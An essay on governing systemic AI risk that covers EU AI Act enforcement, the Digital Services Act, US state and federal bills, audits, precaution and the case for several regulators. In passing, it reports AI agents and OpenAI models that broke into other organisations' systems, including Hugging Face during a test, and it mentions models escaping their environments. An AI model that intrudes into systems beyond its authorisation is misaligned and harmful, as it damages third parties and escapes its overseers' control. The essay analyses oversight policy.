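The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model developers. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, confirmed the requests in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies received requests about copyright that week, but only some developers of the most advanced models received questions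 about safety. Those questions covered how developers prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release.

The Commission's tone hardened in the autumn, after more news about AI agents that had broken into other organisations' systems. On September 11 a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The scientific panel held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents on October 9 (European Commission, *AI Scientific Panel*). That day Virkkunen told the panel that the requests also covered whether developers run models in environments the models cannot escape (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

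On December 4 Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. The Commission said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). So four months after its powers began, the Commission had neither fined the two companies nor formally opened a case against them. AI companies may release several new models in that time, though four months is not long for a regulator.

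Any case would have to address the Act's exemption for research and testing before sale, and lawyers already disagree about how that exemption affects incident reports. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may come from a model's development. Bloomberg's sources think the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

The two provisions can be reconciled if the second applies only to the development of models that later go on sale. That reading would leave a serious gap. If a developer kept its most dangerous model for internal use, the Act would give the AI Office little power over it, perhaps even after the model broke into someone else's computers.

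Outside pressure may also affect enforcement. Soares reports that after the EU announced an 890 million euro fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened serious consequences. Researchers and civil society groups, by contrast, had urged the Commission to use its AI powers early because they feared that a cautious start would set the tone for years.

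The EU AI Act's high-risk rules, which cover hiring and credit scoring, apply to both specialised software and products built on general-purpose models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that the AI Omnibus, this year's package of amendments, postponed these rules from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI inside regulated products. The delay gives companies and standards bodies more time to prepare, but it also means the EU's main AI rules for lenders and recruiters will begin more than a year after its rules for the largest language models.

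### Duties on one developer, risks among many

Even with enough staff and no delays, the AI Office would enforce duties that each apply to a single company and its model. This works well when the danger comes from that model. If the model can help someone build a weapon, its developer can find out by testing and can change it. Such duties work less well for the other risks in the table.

| Case | Closest EU rule | What the rule leaves out |
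|---|---|---|
| Thousands of services depend on one advanced model | Article 55 | Harm that appears only when rival models interact |
| Ten lenders share a credit model | High-risk rules, from December 2027 | The number of good applicants whom all ten reject |
| Two sellers' programs divide a market | Competition law | Programs that do so with no agreement or contact between the firms |
| Many vendors recommend the same crop | None in the AI Act | The total area that farms plant |

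Assessing each release separately can also let risk accumulate. Suppose every developer may release a model if it adds no more than 5% to the risk from models already on the market. If each release adds the full 5%, all of them pass, but the total risk doubles after 15 releases because each developer starts from a level that its rivals have raised. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework had a milder version of this problem. It allowed the company to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but only if this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. A regulator could prevent this accumulation by setting a limit that does not rise as new models are released.

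Kolt and colleagues object that the Act's definition of systemic risk neglects cascades. This is slightly overstated, because the definition covers harm that spreads from a model to the businesses that build on it, and the Code mentions cascading effects. But they are right about the most important cases, because the law has no duty that anyone could apply to a failure with no single advanced model at its source.

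If the law required every AI company to reduce any systemic risk to which it contributes, nobody could say in advance what this meant in practice. For example, a vendor whose AI advises ten of 100 onion farms can give each client sound advice without knowing what the other 90 farms will plant. To fine that vendor, a regulator would have to show what the vendor should have done differently, and a court might reasonably find that it could not have known. Large companies could pay lawyers to write long assessments, but small ones might leave the market, which would make the monoculture worse.

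This is a strong argument against a general duty but not against specific ones. For example, if a ministry required crop-advice vendors to report their plans, each vendor would know what to do, and the ministry could easily see who had not reported.

The European Commission already has the power to examine advanced models together. It can demand access to every major developer's models and evaluate them to investigate systemic risks at EU level, so it could run several together and look for collusion or shared failures. Acting on a bad result would be harder, because an order has to go to a particular developer, which could answer that its model is harmless on its own.

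### The Digital Services Act as a test of broad duties

The results of the EU's broader approach to online platforms give some idea of how vague duties work in practice. The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population.

| | AI Act, for the most advanced models | Digital Services Act, for the largest platforms |
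|---|---|---|
| Risks to assess | Risks specific to high-impact capabilities | Illegal content, and harm to fundamental rights, to elections and public debate, and to health, minors and well-being |
| When | Throughout the model's life | Yearly, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on these risks |
| Outside checks | Commission evaluations, and outside evaluators under the Code | A yearly audit that the platform pays for |
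| Access for researchers | No general right | Approved researchers can request internal data |
| Highest fine | 3% of turnover, or 15 million euros if higher | 6% of turnover |

A platform must consider how its design, recommendation software and users' behaviour contribute to these risks, and then take reasonable measures against them, even if it is not their only cause. This approach is much closer than the AI Act's to how researchers describe systemic risk, although each platform still writes its own assessment.

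The clearest sign that the duty can work is the case of TikTok Lite, an app launched in France and Spain in 2024 that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission opened proceedings that April because TikTok had not first assessed the risks, including addiction among children, and threatened to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself within days, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU. The Commission needed to prove only that TikTok had skipped a required step, not that anyone had become addicted.

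The Commission took much longer to issue its first fine under the Act. It opened a case against X in December 2023 and fined the company 120 million euros two years later for misleading verification badges, a poor public archive of advertisements and obstacles to researchers who wanted data. All three breached specific transparency duties. The parts of the investigation into illegal content and manipulation of information, where the Commission has to judge whether X's measures were good enough, remained open.

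The Commission opened another investigation of X in January 2026 over its chatbot Grok, after manipulated sexual images appeared on the platform, according to Help Net Security. The Commission is examining whether X assessed the risks before it added Grok's features. The Act can therefore apply to a generative model when a large platform builds it into its service, even if the model's developer has met its own duties.

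It is much less clear whether the yearly assessments make society safer. The platforms published their first ones in late 2024. In 2025 the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group, a coalition of campaign and research organisations, complained that the assessments contained too little about design features such as recommendation software, and too little data for outsiders to judge whether the platforms' measures worked. The coalition wants stricter enforcement, but readers can easily check its complaint about data against the reports.

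Researchers could supply some of that evidence. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request platforms' internal data through national regulators. One team could ask several platforms for comparable records and study how a false story moves among them, which no single platform's assessment would show. Platforms also sometimes change a feature only in the EU, so researchers could compare European users with similar users elsewhere before and after the change. The AI Act gives researchers no equivalent right, so those studying whether several companies' models fail together would have to rely on the public versions.

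### American laws and promises

American law on advanced AI is newer and narrower than the EU's. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The largest of them must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For the company with sales of 20 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be about 600 times as large. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

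These laws make safety promises enforceable by requiring developers to follow their own frameworks. But each developer writes its own framework, and the laws concern catastrophes from that developer's own models. A developer could therefore comply fully without considering what its customers' other suppliers are doing.

Congress had three major proposals before it on December 4, 2026, none of them law, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ in how much they would require:

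- **The FRONTIER Act**, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- **The MONITOR Act**, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

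Liability to third parties would suit a case like the Hugging Face intrusion, where the victim and the source are known. It would do little for an applicant rejected by ten lenders, because nobody could easily tell which lender's software caused the harm. A limit on the growth of capabilities is the closest of these ideas to macroprudential regulation. If it applied to all developers at once, it could give banks and other defenders time to repair their software before the next model found more weaknesses. But that growth would be very hard to measure, and a mistake would delay useful models as well as dangerous ones.

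The federal measures already in place are promises by companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due on January 31, 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards those auditors should apply.

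Voluntary audits can still be useful, because they can start sooner than a law can take effect and may find problems that a company's staff have missed. An auditor that worked for several of the six companies might also notice a weakness they share, if its contracts allowed it to compare them. But a company that dislikes the findings can hire a different auditor or leave the accord, and the public may never learn why.

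### What happened when New York required audits

New York City's Local Law 144 imposes a weak legal duty. Since July 2023, it has required employers that use certain hiring software to have it audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for these documents. They found audit reports from 18 employers (about 5%) and notices from 13 (about 3%).

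The other employers did not necessarily break the law, which covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Employers largely decide for themselves whether their software does so. An employer with no published audit may use no such software, may have decided that a manager's involvement exempts it, or may be ignoring the law. Outsiders cannot tell which, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance", and this makes the law hard to evaluate as well as to enforce.

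The published audits were also unusually favourable. They report an impact ratio, which is the rate at which the software selects one group divided by the rate for the most selected group. If it picks 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. Lawyers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning of discrimination, and nearly all the published ratios were above it. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results had a reason to decide that the law did not apply to them, so the published audits cannot show how common bias is.

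Enforcement did little to correct this. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency in charge had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. The agency relied mainly on complaints and had received two in two years, which is not surprising because applicants rarely know that software has rejected them.

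The study covers one city and mostly the law's first months, so it is better evidence about the law's design than about audits in general. A duty is easy to avoid when a company can decide privately that it is exempt. The AI Act does better on this point, because a developer that crosses the computing threshold must notify the Commission and argue for any exemption. But it leaves developers more discretion over which risks to examine beyond the Code's four. If a developer's report doesn't mention cascades, the AI Office will have to find out whether the developer looked for them.

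## When to intervene and which institutions should do it

A regulator that waits for complaints, as New York's did with its hiring law, may learn of a problem very late. Kolt and colleagues argue that regulators must act much earlier when harm can spread through a connected system. They draw on research into pandemics, climate policy and finance, and make three proposals:

1. Act early and at scale. Regulators should have enough staff and money to step in before the harm has fully appeared, and to reach everyone who uses a faulty system.
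2. Adapt the rules to new evidence, while keeping society's broader goals.
3. Accept a lower threshold of proof where harm can spread. If interim tests show that a model has a dangerous ability, for example, a regulator could tighten a safety standard before the final results arrive.

### What a delay costs

Suppose a fault in a widely used program does 1 million euros of damage this week, and the weekly damage doubles every week. After a four-week delay, it reaches 16 million a week. A safeguard would stop the damage at once but cost users 2 million for each week it is in place, so four extra weeks would cost only 8 million.

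The regulator isn't sure the fault exists, though, and proof will take time. Acting now is worthwhile if the probability that the fault is real, multiplied by the damage it would do during the wait, exceeds the cost of the safeguard over the same period.

| Weeks until proof | Cost of the safeguard (millions) | Damage if the fault is real (millions) | Act now if the fault is at least this likely |
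|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 15 | 53% |
| 8 | 16 | 255 | 6% |
| 12 | 24 | 4,095 | 0.6% |

A regulator needs less certainty before acting when proof would take longer to arrive. Kolt and colleagues add that the case for strong measures can even weaken as the evidence improves. Closing a border, for instance, does little once a disease has spread everywhere.

These figures depend on the damage doubling. If it grew by 1 million a week instead, 12 weeks of damage would come to 78 million, and the regulator should wait unless the fault was at least 31% likely. The threshold would be about the same if the damage doubled at first but leveled off at 8 million a week because the fault had reached every user.

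Many systemic harms accumulate at a steady rate, while others grow exponentially. The benefits office's backlog grew by 100 appeals a week, and ten lenders that share a model turn away roughly the same number of good applicants every year. But the price of the Amazon textbook doubled about every three days, and a computer worm can spread even faster while it still has plenty of machines to infect. In the first few weeks, a regulator may not be able to tell from the numbers alone which pattern it is facing. The mechanism is a better guide, particularly whether each affected system can pass the problem on to others.

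The safeguard also has to work, preferably by slowing the spread. If damage doubles every week, a safeguard that halves it without slowing its growth delays it by only a week. Cutting the weekly growth from 100% to 25% reduces the total damage over 12 weeks from 4,095 million to 54 million. Some safeguards make things worse. China, for example, suspended its stock market's circuit breaker within four days of introducing it.

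Finally, the benefits people give up must be small. Kolt and colleagues write that the costs of early action are often linear, as when guardrails are added after a worrying test. This is plausible for guardrails but less so for a ban. Suppose a ban takes the whole program off the market, and the program's benefits start at 0.5 million a week and also double. The lost benefits are then half the damage avoided, however long the wait, so acting early is worthwhile only if the fault is more than 50% likely.

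Kolt and colleagues leave checking these conditions in particular settings to future work. A regulator can use their argument to decide what to find out first, but it is not evidence that harms from AI usually spread like a disease.

### Precaution and its critics

Under the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental and health policy, a government may restrict an activity before anyone has conclusively shown that it causes harm. Often the people who want to carry out the activity must first prove that it is safe. Critics reply that the principle fails a cost-benefit test because it gives too little weight to what people lose without the new technology. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that restrictions carry risks too, so a strict version of the principle would forbid both releasing a new medicine and withholding it.

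Kolt and colleagues would reserve precaution for risks that could spread quickly. Cost-benefit analysis can also favour early action in those cases, as it does in the table.

The probability in the last column is harder to defend. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a sound way to estimate it for most risks from AI. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules of the game. AI has no record of similar cases and no precise model, and forecasters' estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. If one expert puts the chance of the fault at 10% and another at 0.01%, their estimates fall on opposite sides of the 12-week threshold of 0.6%, so the threshold can't settle whether to intervene. Anyone who wants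 a restriction can also justify it by assuming a long enough wait.

Waiting is most useful when better evidence will arrive soon and the danger is not growing. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. They had time to wait for those measurements because any impact was seven years away.

Regulators can avoid part of this problem by starting with steps that are cheap and easy to reverse. If the safeguard cost 100,000 euros a week instead of 2 million, the four-week threshold would fall from 53% to under 3%. Delaying a software update for a few days therefore requires much weaker evidence than banning a product, and a regulator that turns out to be wrong can let the update go ahead.

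### The case for resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor offer the main alternative to strict limits on AI development. They call such limits nonproliferation, and include licences to build powerful models and bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They would rather make society better at absorbing harm, wherever it comes from. Their proposals fall into four groups:

- protecting institutions that AI may weaken, such as a free press
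- funding research on risks and hiring more technical experts in government
- building early-warning systems, requiring companies to report harmful events and protecting whistleblowers
- promoting competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

They call the first three "no regret" policies because these would help whatever AI turns out to be like. The fourth could backfire if AI became superintelligent and hard to control, so they want governments to pursue it cautiously and be ready to change course.

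The case against strict limits is partly practical. Knowledge of how to build capable models is widespread, and the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. Limits could also reduce the number of suppliers, so more products would share the same weaknesses, as computers running Microsoft Windows did when worms spread through them in the 2000s. If the limits failed, society would be underprepared.

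In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that openly available models were only months behind the best ones, so limits could gain a few months at most. In their view, a measure needs a stronger justification if it targets harms that nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses the normal political process. They cite the US government's attempts to restrict encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and later governments reversed those restrictions, and encryption went on to make online banking and shopping possible.

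Narayanan and Kapoor agree with Kolt and colleagues on systemic risk more than one might expect. Narayanan and Kapoor write that if AI is a normal technology, harms such as entrenched discrimination, rising inequality and concentrated power matter far more than a sudden catastrophe. Both groups ask governments to actively collect evidence and build their capacity before a crisis. They disagree mainly over whether a regulator may restrict a company before there is firm evidence of harm.

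In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, and accept that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time". They still describe resilience as the most neglected defence, and warn against preserving existing institutions for their own sake.

Events have weakened one argument in Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay. They reasoned that organisations would try a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones, so a system that misbehaved would fail early and do little damage. But the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test, before anyone had given them a job. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the incident showed resilience, since the damage was limited and the victim's own defences stopped the attack.

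Resilience also costs money. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as an advantage that AI companies would not have to pay for it, but unless the government pays, schools, hospitals and small firms must bear the expense of defending themselves against a risk they did not create. The approach also needs an able government. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that it requires many decision-makers to work well together, and that the United States has a poor record of this.

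A critical review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, notes that the argument does not extend to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that a technology can be unlike any before it even if its effects arrive gradually. The reply still accepts that the policy conclusions may be right, which suggests that governments can invest in backups and early warnings without first settling what AI is.

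### What specialists think would work

Several of these measures also did well in a survey. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 specialists whether each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, harmful bias, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The paper identifies eight measures that had broad support and that respondents often included in their preferred combinations. The table lists these by their lowest level of agreement.

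| Measure | Share who agreed it would work, across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside checks on how a company tests its models | 63–83% |
| Outside audits of models before release | 62–87% |
| Risk committees and similar structures inside companies | 59–79% |
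| Risk limits, set by outsiders, that halt development or release | 51–78% |
| Filters on requests and answers | 51–84% |

Only the filters change the software itself. The other measures depend on people who assess, report or decide, so these specialists clearly thought governance adds something to design. At least 91% of them considered each of the 27 measures technically feasible.

However, the survey measured opinion, and its sample included about 31 academics and 30 people from non-profit organisations but only six from industry. Three of the six authors worked at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules. More importantly, the questions assumed that the law would require each measure, companies would carry it out well and competent regulators would supervise them. New York's hiring audits show how much can go wrong when those assumptions don't hold.

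All 27 measures were also actions a single AI developer would take. Respondents could not choose a joint stress test of rival models, or a limit on how many hospitals depend on one supplier. The survey is therefore useful evidence about which duties specialists would impose on developers, but it barely covers harms that arise between developers.

### Rules that change with the evidence

Adaptive governance revises its rules on a regular cycle as evidence comes in. Kolt and colleagues compared four AI frameworks from the United States, China and the European Union, and found that each could change but none specified what evidence should prompt a change. President Trump revoked one of them, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in January 2025, but that change was not an example of learning from results.

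Kolt and colleagues expected the EU's AI Act to be difficult to amend, yet the EU amended it within two years. The amendments postponed the rules for high-risk systems before those rules had applied, so the EU cannot have been responding to evidence of how well they worked. When rules are flexible, lawmakers can change them in response to political pressure as easily as in response to evidence.

One remedy would be to write the triggers into law. Kolt and colleagues are wary of this because rules that try to foresee every case will miss some. They prefer open-ended standards that leave regulators room to judge, but a regulator with complete discretion can also choose to do nothing. A law could fix the trigger and leave the response open. For example, it might require the regulator to hold an inquiry within three months if all ten lenders reject more than 2% of qualified applicants, but let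 the regulator choose the remedy.

Companies also adapt to rules. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) warns that rules often push harm to where fewer people are watching, while companies learn to comply on paper. Paz argues mostly from theory and gives little evidence about AI, but New York employers who privately decided that the hiring law did not apply to them fit this pattern. Paz recommends simulating a rule before adopting it. Regulators should also measure effects outside the group they regulate, since tighter rules for banks may have moved some lending to investment funds.

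Revising rules frequently also causes problems, because companies can't plan around a rule that may change next year, and every review gives lobbyists another chance to influence it.

### Several regulators instead of one

Galaz and colleagues recommend polycentric governance, in which several independent bodies at different levels share the work. The idea comes mainly from the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who stressed in her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States* (2010), that institutions should fit their setting. Baldwin (2023), in *Empirical research on polycentric governance*, describes a system of nested tiers that coordinate under shared rules. In a river basin, for example, villages might divide the water among their own farms while a regional board limits the total.

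Galaz and colleagues favour polycentric governance because the risks are hard to predict, and they want it to combine voluntary and compulsory rules. An earlier presentation by Galaz (2020) lists it among seven principles of resilience, alongside diversity and redundancy. Having several regulators is a kind of insurance, like planting several varieties of wheat in one field. But Galaz and colleagues give the proposal only a few sentences and do not say which body should do what.

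Having several regulators protects against missed problems only if each one does its job. Suppose five regulators each have an independent 50% chance of noticing a problem, so that all five miss it about 3% of the time. If each assumes that another is watching, and its own chance falls to 10%, all five miss it 59% of the time. A single regulator with sole responsibility and a 50% chance of noticing would do better.

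Dividing the work among institutions can also leave gaps. A competition authority could examine the companies that sell crop advice, an agriculture ministry could inspect farms and an AI regulator could test models, yet none of them might add up how many fields of onions farmers plan to plant. In other areas their work may overlap, so a company has to report the same incident to several authorities on different forms. According to *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI* (2026), such fragmentation is hardest on institutions that are short of lawyers, engineers or money.

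*World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026), a study of a new organisation that China proposed, cites earlier research that counted more than a hundred institutions already involved in governing AI internationally. Most were in Europe, none was in charge of the others, and their functions differed only slightly, which looks more like duplication than a division of labour.

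It is unclear whether a single world regulator would be better than several separate bodies. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020) compares the two approaches using the history of other international regimes. A central body has more political power and is easier for countries with few diplomats to take part in, but it tends to be slow and brittle. With many bodies, a country or company may be able to pick the one that suits it best.

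### What current bodies can compel

Recent events show how unevenly power is spread across these levels. On November 3, 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. Voters sided against the data centres in nearly every case (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, November 2026). The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*.

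Six days later, six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but not the United States, China, Google or Meta. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026) reports that they promised to allow outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. On November 23 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework backed by independent oversight within a year, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*.

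| Body or agreement | Level | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|
| Local ballot measures | Town or county | Limits on building data centres in that area |
| EU AI Office | 27 countries | Tests of advanced models, changes to them and fines |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Nothing, since it is a voluntary promise with no deadlines or common risk limits |
| UN scientific panel on AI | Worldwide | Nothing, since its 40 experts assess evidence and do not prescribe policy |
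| UN Secretary-General | Worldwide | Nothing, unless countries agree to a framework and put it into law |

Local voters can block a data center to protect their water supply and electricity bills, the usual reasons for opposing one, but they cannot decide how anyone uses the models that run there. A developer that one county rejects can also try the next. If enough counties refuse, AI will grow more slowly, although none of them voted on whether it should.

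The voluntary agreements could still be useful. Under the Paris Call, a company that saw its agents misbehave could warn others before an attack. But the signs that OpenAI's staff noticed in May 2026 might not have counted as a serious incident. The UN panel could give governments a common account of the evidence, which would help countries that cannot afford a testing institute. But it cannot demand a company's data, so its reports will depend on what companies and governments choose to share.

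A year is very little time to agree on a binding global framework. Kapoor and Narayanan note that limiting nuclear weapons has taken a treaty, an inspection agency and decades of diplomacy, even though inspectors can look for enriched uranium. They note that AI has no comparable bottleneck. The UN Security Council can make decisions that bind countries, but the United States and China can each veto them. A common form for incident reports would be a more realistic goal for the first year, especially since the OECD has already designed one.

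For many risks, the right institution already exists. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that AI mostly changes activities that fall within traditional jurisdictions, unlike space travel, which opened up new territory. A sensible rule would give the lead to the most local body that can both see the whole problem and stop it. The online marketplace would lead on sellers' pricing software, the grid operator on data centres and the agriculture ministry on crop advice. Only a few dangers would need a worldwide lead, such as a model that could help people attack computers anywhere. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) proposes a similar division, with common rules for catastrophic dangers and room for countries to experiment with the rest. Naming one lead body for each risk would also make it harder for the others to shift the blame.

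### Capture, expertise and large firms

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the regulator serves the industry instead of the public. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) suggests that spreading authority makes capture harder, because a company would have to win over many bodies that can each block a decision. The suggestion is theoretical, and the effect depends on what each body can do alone. Suppose a company has an independent 20% chance of capturing each of five regulators. If any one regulator can order a repair, the company has to capture all five to prevent one, and its chance of doing so is about 1 in 3,000. If all five must approve the order, the company needs only one, and its chance of capturing at least one is 67%.

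A body that can block decisions can stop a bad rule, but it may also stop a good one. Kapoor and Narayanan blame much of the American government's weakness on veto points that have accumulated over decades. To resist regulatory capture without causing paralysis, a law could let several authorities independently investigate and issue temporary orders, which a court would then review.

Regulators may also know too little. The EU's AI Office is already short of staff, and companies can pay specialists far more than governments do. Borrowing staff from those companies would bring in expertise but increase the risk of regulatory capture. Outside evaluators can help, as can the automated oversight that Kolt and colleagues expect to become necessary. Managing systemic risk also requires knowledge that AI companies don't have. For example, engineers at a grid operator understand voltage better than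 model developers do, and they mainly need the right to ask what a data centre's controls will do.

The objection that rules favor large firms is based on fixed costs. If complying with a rule costs 2 million euros a year, a company with annual sales of 20 billion euros spends 0.01% of its sales on compliance, while one with sales of 10 million spends 20%. If small firms leave the market as a result, the rule adds to the monoculture it may have been meant to prevent.

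Legislators usually respond by exempting small companies. This makes sense when the danger comes from the most powerful models, because few small companies can afford to train them. It works badly for the onion farms, where ten small vendors with ten clients each can cause the same swings as one large vendor. A duty to report planned crops would have to cover all of them, so it must take little effort to meet. Each vendor would only need to report one number per crop, which its software has already calculated.
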